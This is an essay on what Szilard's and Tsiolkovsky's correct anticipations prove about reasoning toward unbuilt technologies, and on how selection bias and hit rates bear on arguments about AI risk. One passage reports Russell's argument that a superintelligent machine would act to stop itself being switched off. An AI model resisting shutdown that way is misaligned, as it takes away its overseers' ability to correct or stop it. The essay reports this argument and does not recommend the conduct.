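# What isolated successful technology anticipations prove about a priori reasoning

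## The example of Szilard and the two claims drawn from it

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London as a refugee, thought of a way to release the energy inside atomic nuclei. A neutron would strike a nucleus and make it give off more than one neutron, and those would strike other nuclei, so the reaction would sustain itself and grow. He knew of no element in which this would happen, and physicists found one, uranium, only after the discovery of fission (the splitting of a nucleus) in December 1938. In 1942, in Chicago, Szilard was part of the team that ran the first chain reaction, and in 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb.

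People who argue that advanced AI is dangerous often bring up Szilard, because critics accuse them of fearing something that exists only in thought. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) cites the *Washington Post*, which called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" that came out of thought experiments, and quoted critics who found such claims closer to religion than to research. The nuclear chain reaction also existed only in thought for some years, and its danger was real. In 2015 Katja Grace published a report on the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. According to *New report*, the Future of Life Institute's notice of her work, others had said that Szilard predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully acted to reduce the risk, and Grace wanted to check whether that was true and whether it held lessons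 for AI.

### How writers on AI use the story

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell pairs Szilard with Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the day. On September 11, 1933, Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting useful power out of atoms were "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. By Russell's reckoning, the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours. That is generous, since Szilard had no material to run the reaction in, but it doesn't undermine Russell's conclusion that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity. He is addressing AI researchers who now deny that their own field can reach its long-term goals. He does not claim that it will reach them, only that it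 would be prudent to prepare. Russell had already told the story in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), where he added that none of it proves that AI will be the end of the world.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses Rutherford in much the same way in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He also cites Enrico Fermi, who called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, and Wilbur Wright, who by his own account thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he achieved it. Ord concludes that eminent scientists' dismissal of a technology is a reason to doubt that technology, but not a reason to bet our lives against it. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, an essay replying to Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes these passages and points out that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all relied on the same few cases, probably because they had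 read one another or a common source.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares draw their lesson from Szilard himself. In the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they present him as the first person to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly. They add that even he could not have told the American government in 1939 that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They divide predictions into "easy calls and hard calls" and sort their own the same way. They say they know that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal, but do not know when it will arrive.

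So the one story has at least three morals, which are not equally strong:

1. Experts who call a technology impossible can be wrong.
2. A person can foresee, by thinking, a technology that nobody has built.
3. When careful people reason their way to a conclusion about an unbuilt technology, such as advanced AI, others should trust that conclusion.

Rutherford's mistake is enough to show that experts can be wrong about future technology, and it would show this even if Szilard had discovered the chain reaction by accident in a laboratory. The claim that reasoning can foresee a technology does require Szilard to have reasoned well, but it doesn't depend on Rutherford's mistake. Whether to trust such reasoning depends on how it usually turns out, which one case cannot show. Russell and Ord, to their credit, stop at the claim about experts. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to the claim about trust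 when they compare their own forecast to Szilard's, though their case that AI would be lethal rests on separate arguments in the book. Mostly, readers move from one claim to the next on their own, which is easy to do because the same story is used for each.

### What conceptual reasoning is

An *anticipation* is a statement, made before a technology exists, that the technology is possible or would behave in a certain way. One way to arrive at an anticipation is *conceptual reasoning*, which means working out what a thing would do from general principles and accepted theory, without building or testing it. Szilard reasoned this way about neutrons and nuclei.

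The AI debate offers an example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, where Russell replies to people who say that "we can always just switch it off". He argues that a machine pursuing the objective its makers gave it will fail to reach that objective if someone switches it off. A machine of superhuman intelligence will foresee this and take steps to prevent it, even without a fear of death or a wish to live. Russell had no superintelligent machine to observe, so his argument rests on premises and an inference. A critic can attack either, for instance by denying that future machines will pursue fixed objectives in this single-minded way.

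Someone who *extrapolates a trend* works differently, by taking a series of measurements and extending the line. Yudkowsky and Soares report that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. A person who concludes from those figures that the date will keep moving closer is extrapolating, and can do so without any idea of how a general AI would work. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to this habit in *The Myth Of AI*, a 2014 talk on the website Edge. He was criticizing people who think that because our understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, we will soon understand all of it. He argued that you cannot infer from acceleration that you will arrive soon if you do not know how far away the goal is. This is a good objection to extrapolation, but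 it does not apply to Szilard, who had no rising curve of atomic power to extend.

A *guess* comes with no reasons that anyone else can check. It may still come true, and people may later remember it as insight. It differs from insight in that a competent critic could not have looked for an error in it before the outcome was known. Such a critic could have gone through Szilard's idea step by step and asked which element would give off the extra neutrons, but a hunch about the year in which people will fly has no steps to check.

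Writers sometimes loosely call conceptual reasoning "a priori". Philosophers reserve the term for what a person can know independently of experience, such as that seven and five make twelve. Szilard's idea relied on experimental results. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron by experiment only the year before, and everything physicists knew about the energy in nuclei came from laboratories. Russell's argument about the off switch likewise relies on how engineers build AI systems, which is to give them an objective and have them optimize it. In this debate, "a priori" can only mean before the technology exists. Anticipations vary enormously in how much tested knowledge goes into their premises, and that probably affects how often they come true.

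### Existence and reliability

The *existence claim* is that conceptual reasoning can foresee a technology before anyone has built it, because it has done so at least once. One genuine case proves this, just as one winning ticket proves that a lottery ticket can win.

The *reliability claim* is that conclusions reached by such reasoning are true in a large share of cases. One success does not establish this, just as one punctual morning does not show that the 8:10 bus is usually on time. How large the share must be depends on how the conclusion will be used. A one-in-ten chance that a bridge will collapse justifies closing it, though the same chance of rain would not justify cancelling a picnic.

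Testing a claim of reliability requires a *denominator*, which is the total number of comparable anticipations, right and wrong. The *hit rate* is the number of correct anticipations divided by the denominator. A goalkeeper who has saved nine penalties has a hit rate of 75 percent if they faced twelve, but only 10 percent if they faced ninety.

It is hard to know how many technologies people have tried to anticipate, because failures leave fewer traces than successes. *Survivorship bias* is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter. For example, people admire the solid old houses in their town and conclude that builders used to be better, forgetting the shoddy houses that fell down long ago. Anticipations are filtered by fame, and Szilard's idea is in the history books because the bomb worked. If an equally able physicist of the 1930s reasoned just as carefully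 toward a device that turned out to be impossible, few people today would have reason to mention it.

### Feasibility, timing and behavior

Saying that Szilard was right doesn't specify what he was right about. A prediction about a technology can be a *feasibility claim* (that someone can build it), a *timing claim* (when someone will build it), or a *behavior claim* (how it will act once it exists). The same person can be good at making one kind of claim and bad at making another.

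Szilard's great success was a prediction about feasibility. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Grace's findings, credits him with predicting that a chain reaction was possible and that it could yield a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. The second prediction is a broad claim about behavior. He offered little on timing. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay that relates the bomb's history to AI, quotes the letter he prepared for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The closest the quoted passage comes to a date is its prediction that a chain reaction in uranium would almost certainly become possible "in the immediate future". The first such reaction took place three years and four months later.

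Timing can decide whether it is wise to act on a correct prediction. Gwern gives the example of the online shops eToys and Pets.com in *Timing Technology*. An investor who believed that Americans would one day spend a lot on toys and dog food online was right, but would still have been ill-advised to act on that belief then.

Behavior claims have a mixed record even inside nuclear physics. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's companion, describes how Fermi started up the first reactor in December 1942. He announced beforehand that the next withdrawal of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without leveling off. As he expected, it then doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, an increase of about 16,000 times. Twelve years later, in the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb, the explosion was three times as powerful as its designers had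 calculated. They had the best nuclear theory in the world and knew that the bomb was feasible, but they miscalculated its power because they wrongly assumed that one ingredient, the isotope lithium-7, was inert. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction. They mean this as a warning about building AI, but it also makes predictions of how AI will behave harder to trust, including alarming ones, unless those predictions don't depend on the details.

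The denials that Russell answers in *IEEE Spectrum* can be divided in the same way. A report by AI100, a long-running study of the field, said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, which is a denial of feasibility. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which Russell reads as essentially a point about timing. People who say we could just switch the machine off are making a claim about behavior. Rutherford's "moonshine" is an awkward precedent for the AI100 report but has very little to do with the off switch. The maxim about human ingenuity does not apply neatly there either, since a skeptic may reply that ingenious humans will also find ways to control their machines.

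Ord's own estimate of the danger divides in the same way. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he gives a 10 percent chance that humanity loses control of its future to AI this century. He puts the chance that someone creates an AI more intelligent than humanity within the next hundred years at about 50 percent. If that happens, he gives humanity an 80 percent chance of staying in charge, which leaves a 20 percent chance of failure, and half of 20 percent is 10. The 50 percent combines feasibility with timing, while the 20 percent is mostly about how the machines and humanity would behave. Ord does not invoke Szilard for either number, and someone who did would have to say which of the two the example is meant to raise. Ord also does not expect history to repeat itself. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) advises readers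 to treat that history as another traveler's account of a journey in a nearby land, and not as a map.

Skeptics also argue from examples. Russell quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who observed that people have feared every new technology since weavers threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Etzioni concluded that fear of AI comes from the same ignorance. His argument also generalizes from remembered cases, and the same definitions apply to it.

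With these terms defined, evidence can answer several questions. How much had Szilard worked out in 1933, and what does one success of that kind prove? How many comparable anticipations failed, and what is the hit rate in a sample chosen before looking at the results? Did skeptics choose their lists of false alarms more fairly than believers chose their lists of vindicated prophets? Do the arguments for AI risk depend on conceptual reasoning being usually right, or only on its being right often enough that ignoring it would be reckless?

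## What a single correct anticipation establishes

The argument from one success to the existence claim has four premises:

1. Someone stated that a technology was possible, or what it would do, before it existed.
2. That person arrived at the statement by conceptual reasoning.
3. The statement was right because the reasoning was right, and not by luck.
4. The technology works as the statement described.

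If a single case meets all four conditions, the existence claim follows, but a case can fail any of them. Szilard's meets them less well than his reputation suggests, because people treat two of his statements as one. He said that a certain kind of element would sustain a chain reaction. He also hoped that such an element existed, and he looked in the wrong places for five years.

### What Rutherford denied

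Rutherford's claim in his "moonshine" speech was narrower than the word suggests. According to the report in *The Times*, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he was talking about firing protons at atoms. He said a proton could release much more energy than it carried, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way. He had good evidence from his own laboratory, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with protons in 1932. Each hit released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles), and accelerating each proton took roughly half a million. They would have recovered that energy if one proton in thirty-five had hit. Fewer than one in a million did, because protons and nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other.

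Backreaction therefore calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context, and Europhysics News (2011) adds that it is true of any single reaction and that only a chain reaction changes this. This is a little too kind to Rutherford. In Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), the editors quote a biography in which Rutherford says that we are not likely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent. That claim covers neutrons as well as protons. In an interview on Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller remembered a lecture in which Rutherford spent at least twenty minutes on the fools who hoped for nuclear energy. As Teller recalled, Rutherford's reason was that it is so hard to get nuclei close to each other. That is a good reason for protons, but it doesn't apply to neutrons, which have no charge for a nucleus to repel.

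Backreaction reports a different explanation from the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might unlock the energy and deliberately played the prospect down to delay a terrible weapon for as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes Rutherford as afraid that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. That fear alone doesn't establish that he lied, however. If Jenkin is right, the speech is poor evidence that experts make bad forecasts, but Szilard's reasoning is no better or worse for it.

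### The conditional

By his own account, Szilard was crossing Southampton Row in London when it occurred to him that if some element emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

Everything after the "if" follows from things physicists already knew. Even a slow neutron can enter a nucleus. If every neutron yields two, their number doubles with each round. Teller counted a thousand after ten rounds and a million after twenty. After about eighty, there are as many neutrons as nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium.

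Some neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. A sphere's neutron production grows with its volume and its losses grow roughly with its surface area, so doubling the radius multiplies production by eight but losses by only about four. Above some size, production exceeds losses. Szilard included this minimum size, the *critical mass*, in a patent application in the spring of 1934, and he thought he was the first to develop the concept.

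This is conceptual reasoning, and it is correct whichever element turns out to fit, but it needs one qualification. In 1939 Szilard, Fermi and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water and found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed. They were inclined to conclude that such a system would sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek told them they were wrong. The water was absorbing neutrons too, and with less water the uranium would absorb more of them without splitting. So the element must emit enough neutrons to make up for every other loss in the system as well as those it absorbs itself.

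### The element

Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, which was a reasonable choice. A nucleus can break up by itself only if it weighs more than its pieces, because the surplus mass becomes energy. According to the masses published at the time, beryllium weighed more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it would break into. It should have been breaking up on its own, but it wasn't, so Szilard supposed that it needed a neutron from outside to trigger the breakup.

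Szilard's *Biographical Data and List of Publications of Leo Szilard* describes how he and six colleagues used X-rays to measure the energy needed to knock a neutron out of beryllium, which was between about 1.5 and 2 million electronvolts. Beryllium is lighter than its pieces, so splitting it uses energy instead of releasing it. The measurement helped persuade the physicist Hans Bethe to revise the published mass of helium, which was wrong.

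Szilard knew that he was searching rather than deducing. He wanted to hire someone to test all ninety-two elements one by one, which would have been unnecessary if he had already deduced which one would work. He estimated the cost at £2,000, and the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money for him but failed. In 1938 Szilard investigated indium, which had behaved oddly under neutrons, and found an ordinary explanation. On December 21 he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent, asking to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work.

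That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium breaks in two when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January 1939 from his friend, the physicist Eugene Wigner. He saw at once that the fragments had too many neutrons for their charge and ought to release some, and he cancelled his letter to the Admiralty.

Even then, reasoning alone could not settle whether uranium would allow a chain reaction. Fermi had had the same idea, but when the physicist Isidor Rabi passed on Szilard's worries, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When pressed for a number, he put the chance that uranium would emit neutrons and allow a chain reaction at 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* sensibly concludes from the figure that Fermi did not yet have most of the information needed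 to answer the question. Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn used a borrowed $2,000, a rented gram of radium and a block of beryllium to find, in one afternoon that March, that uranium gives off about two neutrons per fission.

| Part of the idea | How physicists came to know it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons exist and have no charge | Chadwick's experiment | 1932 |
| An element that multiplies neutrons could sustain a chain reaction | Szilard's reasoning | 1933 |
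| The reaction needs a minimum mass | Szilard's reasoning | 1934 |
| Uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron | Hahn and Strassmann's experiment | December 1938 |
| The fragments should emit neutrons | Reasoning by Szilard and, separately, Fermi | January 1939 |
| They emit enough of them to make a chain reaction possible | Experiments in New York and Paris | Early 1939 |
| Uranium with graphite should work | Szilard's calculations | July 1939 |
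| It does work | The experiment in Chicago | December 1942 |

Short versions of the story tend to leave out the middle of this table. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online companion, goes straight from the street crossing in 1933 to Rabi's conversation with Fermi in 1939. Between those events, Szilard gave up on the idea, and then fission was discovered, which revived it.

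### The date and the patent

The usual date for the idea is September 12, 1933, the morning after Rutherford spoke. The historian Richard Rhodes gives this date in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Szilard himself was vaguer. The *Reminiscences*, which come from tapes he made around 1960, place the idea around the time of the September meeting, and a draft of his memoirs, *England 1933* (1967), says only that it was the fall. Ord concedes in a footnote that there is some debate about the timing and about how much of the puzzle Szilard had solved. The dispute weakens the claim that Rutherford's denial lasted less than a day, but it doesn't affect the first premise, because Szilard filed a patent application on March 12, 1934, well over four years before anyone knew of fission.

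It is harder to say how much he had solved. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through the secret patent line by line on his blog, Restricted Data, and found a good idea in what he calls "a fog of wrongness". The main example is a chain with two alternating steps. Carbon absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together and gives off a single one, and then beryllium absorbs the single one and gives off a pair. Nobody had shown that such pairs existed. Even if they did, each round would end with as many particles as it began with, so the reaction would never grow. Each round would yield about 3.3 million electronvolts, compared with about 200 million from the fission of one uranium nucleus.

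The patent also mentions a branching reaction in beryllium, in which one neutron goes in and two come out. Wellerstein calculates that this reaction loses energy. He concludes that the patent doesn't describe a bomb, or really a reactor, and that a sensible person in 1934 could have dismissed it.

Gene Dannen, who has spent years researching Szilard's life, objected in the comments that Rutherford had proposed clusters of neutrons in 1920, so they were not a crank's invention. An inventor who knows the patent system claims as many variations as possible, which can look like confusion later. Szilard's original application included chains of ordinary single neutrons. Szilard also wrote in the patent that he could produce an explosion above a critical thickness, which Dannen considers a description of a bomb.

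In a 1957 letter, Szilard attributed the secrecy to the risk that a working chain reaction could set off violent explosions. But according to MIRI's summary of Grace's report on the episode, it is unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the technology or to interest the military, and it did neither.

Dannen and Wellerstein also disagree about uranium. Szilard's application of March 1934 named uranium and thorium as examples of "metastable" elements, whose nuclei are heavy enough to release energy when they break apart. His evidence was that both emit alpha particles. Dannen counts this as naming the right answer. Wellerstein thinks it a coincidence, because emitting alpha particles does not show that an element will multiply neutrons. He warns against picking the correct pieces out of a mass of errors once we know the outcome.

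Wellerstein has the stronger argument here. The point about energy was sound, since heavy nuclei release energy when they split, but it applies equally to radium and to thorium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. Dannen is right about the general principle, though. Reactors and bombs work through a reaction in which each neutron releases more neutrons, in a mass above a critical size.

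The fourth premise is true of the patent's principle but false of most of its machinery. Wellerstein's generous view, which seems fair, is that Szilard did not have to catch up when fission was discovered. The historian Spencer Weart notes that Szilard alone had been concentrating on the problem for more than five years.

### The lucky guesser

If a man in 1933 had drawn uranium from a hat containing the names of the ninety-two elements and announced that it would one day power cities, he would have been early and right, but nobody would credit him with foresight. He might instead have reasoned that heavier fuels are better, because coal holds more heat than straw, and that uranium, the heaviest element known, would therefore power cities. That argument starts from a general principle, but it is still a bad argument, and its conclusion is true for unrelated reasons.

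The third premise is meant to exclude the man who named uranium. One way to apply it is to ask whether the person would still have made the statement if the fact that made it true had been different. The man would still have named uranium if it had absorbed neutrons and released none.

Szilard's conditional passes this test. If neutrons had carried a positive charge, his argument would have failed. He knew this, since the patent covers any particle of suitable mass that has no positive charge. His naming of uranium fails the test, because uranium would have emitted alpha particles even if it did not multiply neutrons, and he would still have listed it.

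H. G. Wells falls between the physicist and the man with the hat. In his novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, atomic energy runs industry, and atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war in 1956. The novel dates the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, and Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie announced it early in 1934. Wells had read a chemist's popular book about radium, which gave him some basis for the energy and the bombs but none for the date. Szilard read the novel in 1932 and reasonably took it for fiction. It still shaped what he did two years later, since he says he knew from Wells what a chain reaction would mean.

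Even Szilard's best work depended partly on luck. He did not know whether any element would satisfy his condition, and there could easily have been none. His conditional would then have been just as true and just as well argued, but his patent would be only a historical curiosity. He foresaw by reasoning how a technology would work if a certain material existed, which is enough for the existence claim but is less than foreseeing the atomic bomb.

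### Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation

Spaceflight is a cleaner example. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published a formula for the speed that a rocket can reach. He derived it from the conservation of momentum. When a rocket of mass *m* throws out a little gas backward at speed *vₑ*, it gains a little speed forward, and the two momenta must balance:

*m dv = −vₑ dm*

Adding up these small gains from full tanks (*m₀*) to empty ones (*m₁*) gives the total gain in speed:

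*Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)*

A rocket that weighs 100 tonnes with fuel and 10 tonnes without, and whose exhaust leaves at 4 kilometers per second, gains about 9.2 kilometers per second, which is 4 times the natural logarithm of 10. A low orbit around the Earth requires about 7.8, plus one or two more to make up for gravity and air resistance on the way up, so this rocket would just about reach orbit. Space rockets are mostly fuel because speed grows with the logarithm of the mass ratio. If this rocket's starting mass were 200 tonnes and its empty mass still 10, the gain would rise only to 12 kilometers per second.

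Chemists had already measured the heat that hydrogen gives off when it burns in oxygen, so Tsiolkovsky did not have to hope for an undiscovered substance. That figure implies that the exhaust cannot go much faster than 5 kilometers per second, and modern hydrogen engines reach about 4.4. The first liquid-fueled rocket flew in 1926 and the first satellite in 1957, and engineers still use Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation. Luck is not a plausible explanation for his success, because he derived the equation from the conservation of momentum, which is the reason it is correct.

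The case also has weak points. Rockets had existed for centuries, so Tsiolkovsky anticipated only their use to reach space, and the British mathematician William Moore had worked out much the same mathematics in the early nineteenth century. The equation also doesn't guarantee that anyone can build an engine and tanks so light that fuel makes up nine-tenths of the weight. Tsiolkovsky's prediction was therefore conditional, like Szilard's, but his condition was about what engineers could build and he could put numbers on it in advance, whereas Szilard's was about an unknown fact of nature.

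### Hume's objection

David Hume would have objected to the second premise. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that nobody can discover by reason alone what effects a thing will have. Adam, even with perfect faculties, could not have inferred from the transparency of water that it would drown him. Hume added that no one imagines a priori argument could have revealed that gunpowder explodes.

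The atomic bomb is a good modern substitute for Hume's gunpowder example, as Nielsen (2023) shows in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* without mentioning Hume. Nothing about two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry, suggests that pushing them together very fast would destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said that the bomb would never go off, and that he was speaking as an expert in explosives. Nielsen argues that the bomb becomes plausible only to someone who understands a great deal of physics. All of that physics depended on experiments.

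The strongest form of the objection is that reasoning about causes can never be better than the experience that goes into it, and that a person cannot tell by thinking alone where that experience runs out. Szilard's beryllium argument is an example. His inference was valid and used the best figures available. He could have gone over it for another year without finding the error, because the error was in someone else's measurement of helium.

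Szilard and Tsiolkovsky do not refute this, only the cruder view that nobody can know what a thing will do until someone has built it and watched, which Hume did not hold. In the same part of the *Enquiry*, he says that geometry helps us apply a law of motion about the mass and speed of moving bodies to the design of machines, although we owe the law itself to experience. Tsiolkovsky did much the same with calculus.

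Hume also had a deeper doubt about whether experience gives us any reason to expect the future to resemble the past. That doubt applies to predictions about familiar devices like kettles as much as to predictions about unbuilt technologies, so it gives us no special reason to distrust predictions about unbuilt ones.

A follower of Hume can still ask how far an anticipation goes beyond what people have tested. The rocket equation hardly does, since every object anyone had ever pushed was evidence for it. Szilard went further. Each step in his reasoning was of a familiar kind, but nobody had seen an element multiply neutrons, and confirming that step took five years and somebody else's experiment. The objection is strongest against anticipations whose main premise is about something nobody has observed, even in part.

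### The lottery objection

Suppose the four premises are true of Tsiolkovsky, and of the part of Szilard's idea that Szilard himself derived. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, doubts that such results are worth much. He was discussing Russell's use of Rutherford, which he had once liked. He now found it uncomfortably similar to an argument he despises, that AI must be safe because people once worried needlessly about coffee.

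He argues that if you doubt you will win the lottery, nobody can prove you wrong by pointing to someone who won. The winner is not even weak evidence against you, and you can reasonably stay very confident that you will lose. He thinks an existence proof can only refute someone who is absolutely certain, and that few people are.

This is a valid objection to inferring from one success that the next prediction will succeed, but the existence claim doesn't rely on that inference. It only contradicts the view that conceptual reasoning *never* foresees an unbuilt technology. The lottery comparison makes this contradiction look worthless because everybody already knows that people win lotteries. A winner would be important news to someone who suspected that the organizers had printed no winning tickets. Whether the winner was a random ticket holder or someone the organizers had searched for and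 put on television would matter a great deal for estimating the odds, but not for showing that a winning ticket existed.

A small calculation shows how much such a person should change their mind. Suppose they think it equally likely that conceptual reasoning about unbuilt technology never works and that it works one time in ten. They should then give the next such anticipation a 5 percent chance of being right. One genuine success rules out the first possibility and doubles the chance for the following anticipation to 10 percent, which means it is still probably wrong.

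Hume did not believe the universal denial, and Rutherford's denial was about atomic energy, not about reasoning. People who dismiss extinction by AI as purely hypothetical come closest to believing it, and Szilard's bomb is a fair reply to them. If pressed, most would probably retreat to saying that such reasoning is *usually* wrong, which no single case can refute. That retreat is still useful, because a critic who can no longer dismiss an argument as only a thought experiment has to say which premise is false. Alexander says he has used existence proofs for this purpose himself, to show that a line of argument sometimes fails and so force people to try something more sophisticated.

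A critic can also argue more narrowly that conceptual reasoning works where exact laws govern simple things such as neutrons and exhaust gas, but fails for things that learn, plan or respond to what people do. This claim is much harder to refute, because the successes of Szilard and Tsiolkovsky don't count against it, and neither would more examples from physics. A counterexample would need someone to have correctly reasoned out how a complicated, adaptive system would behave before anyone had built one.

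## Why reliability needs a count of the misses

A critic who says that conceptual reasoning about unbuilt technology is usually wrong is questioning its *reliability*, the probability that a conclusion is true given that the method produced it. Szilard and Tsiolkovsky provide two true conclusions, but calculating that probability also requires the total number of conclusions the method has produced, including the false ones.

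This probability is easy to confuse with its reverse, the probability that somebody foresaw a technology given that it now exists. Suppose historians listed the hundred most important inventions of the twentieth century and found that somebody had reasoned out sixty of them in advance. If those thinkers and others like them had put forward 3,000 ideas in all, their hit rate would be only 2 percent. The other 2,940 ideas could not appear on the list because it contains only things that worked.

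### How easily a search finds one success

Suppose *N* people each reason their way to a conclusion about a different unbuilt technology, and each has the same probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. Each is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability that at least one is right is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

Suppose 200 people each make one prediction using the method. A skeptic thinks the method is right 2 percent of the time, and a believer thinks it is right half the time. If the skeptic is correct, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.98. If the believer is correct, at least one success is practically certain. Both should expect anyone who looks back over the 200 to find a success like Szilard's, so finding one does almost nothing to settle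 their disagreement.

The result is very different if someone picks one of the 200 blindly and that person turns out to have been right. The believer gave this a probability of 0.5 and the skeptic 0.02, so the outcome favors the believer by 25 to 1. An onlooker who began with no preference between them should now be 96 percent confident in the believer's figure. The successful thinker could be the same person in both cases, but the *selection rule*, the procedure by which the example came to be cited, is different.

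| People searched | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 0.02 | Chance if *p* = 0.5 | How strongly a success favors *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random draw) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 25 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.999 | about 5.5 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.64 | nearly 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.98 | nearly 1 | about 1.02 to 1 |

Szilard's success is stronger evidence that a priori reasoning is reliable if there were few other thinkers people could have cited had he failed. If there were only ten, it is quite good evidence. Nobody knows the number, but 200 doesn't seem too high for all the physicists, engineers and inventors who reasoned about a machine they couldn't yet build, and in that case his success is much weaker evidence.

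Adding a few more examples helps only a little. Among 200 people, the skeptic expects four successes on average and the believer expects a hundred. If the skeptic is right, there is still a 57 percent chance of four or more, so four excellent cases shift the odds toward the believer by less than 2 to 1. Sixty cases would shift them far more, because that many would be very unlikely if the skeptic were right.

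Real thinkers are not independent, which complicates the count. Ord notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau also thought of a neutron chain reaction, in 1934, and that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week of the news of fission. Counting Szilard, five people had the same idea. They had learned the same physics and were likely to be right or wrong together, so their agreement is poor evidence of how often physicists are right about other devices. Likewise, a hundred alchemists working from one mistaken theory are closer to one miss than to a hundred. When many people share their premises, the effective *N* is smaller than the number of people, and a success that someone had to search for is somewhat stronger evidence than the table suggests.

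People can also select examples without meaning to, by passing on the stories that fit. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg describes a 1940 *Scientific American* article, titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", that reassured readers about chain reactions in uranium. When it came up on Twitter, it suited the current debate about AI almost too well, so he first checked that it wasn't a modern forgery and found that it was genuine. People probably wouldn't have shared a 1940 article that correctly told readers not to worry about something else.

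### Aird's footnote and two replies

Michael Aird made the same point about failed denials in a 2020 footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting?*. As he described the evidence, people who went looking for experts' mistakes about technology found four clear ones. He thought this almost as likely if experts' forecasts are right 99 percent of the time as if they are right 1 percent of the time. He would have drawn a different conclusion if the four had been the first four forecasts in a random sample. The chance of four straight mistakes would then be one in a hundred million if experts are right 99 percent of the time, and 96 percent if they are right 1 percent of the time.

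Aird's argument depends on experts having made many forecasts, but he doesn't say how many. If experts are right 99 percent of the time and have made 1,000 comparable forecasts, the chance that at least four were wrong is about 99 percent, and his conclusion follows. If they have made only 100, the chance is about 2 percent, and four mistakes would be strong evidence that they are less accurate than that. Experts have surely made thousands of confident statements about future technology, so the argument in Aird's footnote holds. Aird also found flaws in each of the four cases, and suggested that writers who keep returning to such unclear examples may have had trouble finding clear ones. He called this weak evidence because he had not searched for better examples himself.

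In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only a hundred important technological advances, and nuclear weapons and aircraft are two of them, then the chance that another important advance will take almost the whole world by surprise is at least 2 percent. This is correct, because those two cases still count as surprises whatever the other 98 turn out to be. But the argument gives only a minimum and doesn't show how much higher the true figure is. Aird accepted the point but said that it covers only the most important technologies, while Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes write as if they meant technology forecasts in general.

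Kokotajlo's argument does not apply to Szilard's success. A list of important technologies is the right population for measuring how often technologies surprise people, but it leaves out anticipations of devices that never worked, which must be counted to measure how often anticipations come true. If there were 3,000 anticipations and two known successes, the guaranteed minimum success rate would be less than a tenth of one percent. So the argument works when someone can list the whole population by a rule that doesn't depend on how the cases turned out, and the list is short.

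Ben Pace defended small samples with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. Someone with no feeling for grams cannot say whether a jelly baby weighs a tenth of a gram or a thousand grams, but after weighing one from the packet, they know roughly what to expect of the others. Pace thought the expert forecasts worked similarly. Learning that someone had confidently called a technology very distant when it was only days or months away was surprising, and it greatly narrowed the range of theories worth considering.

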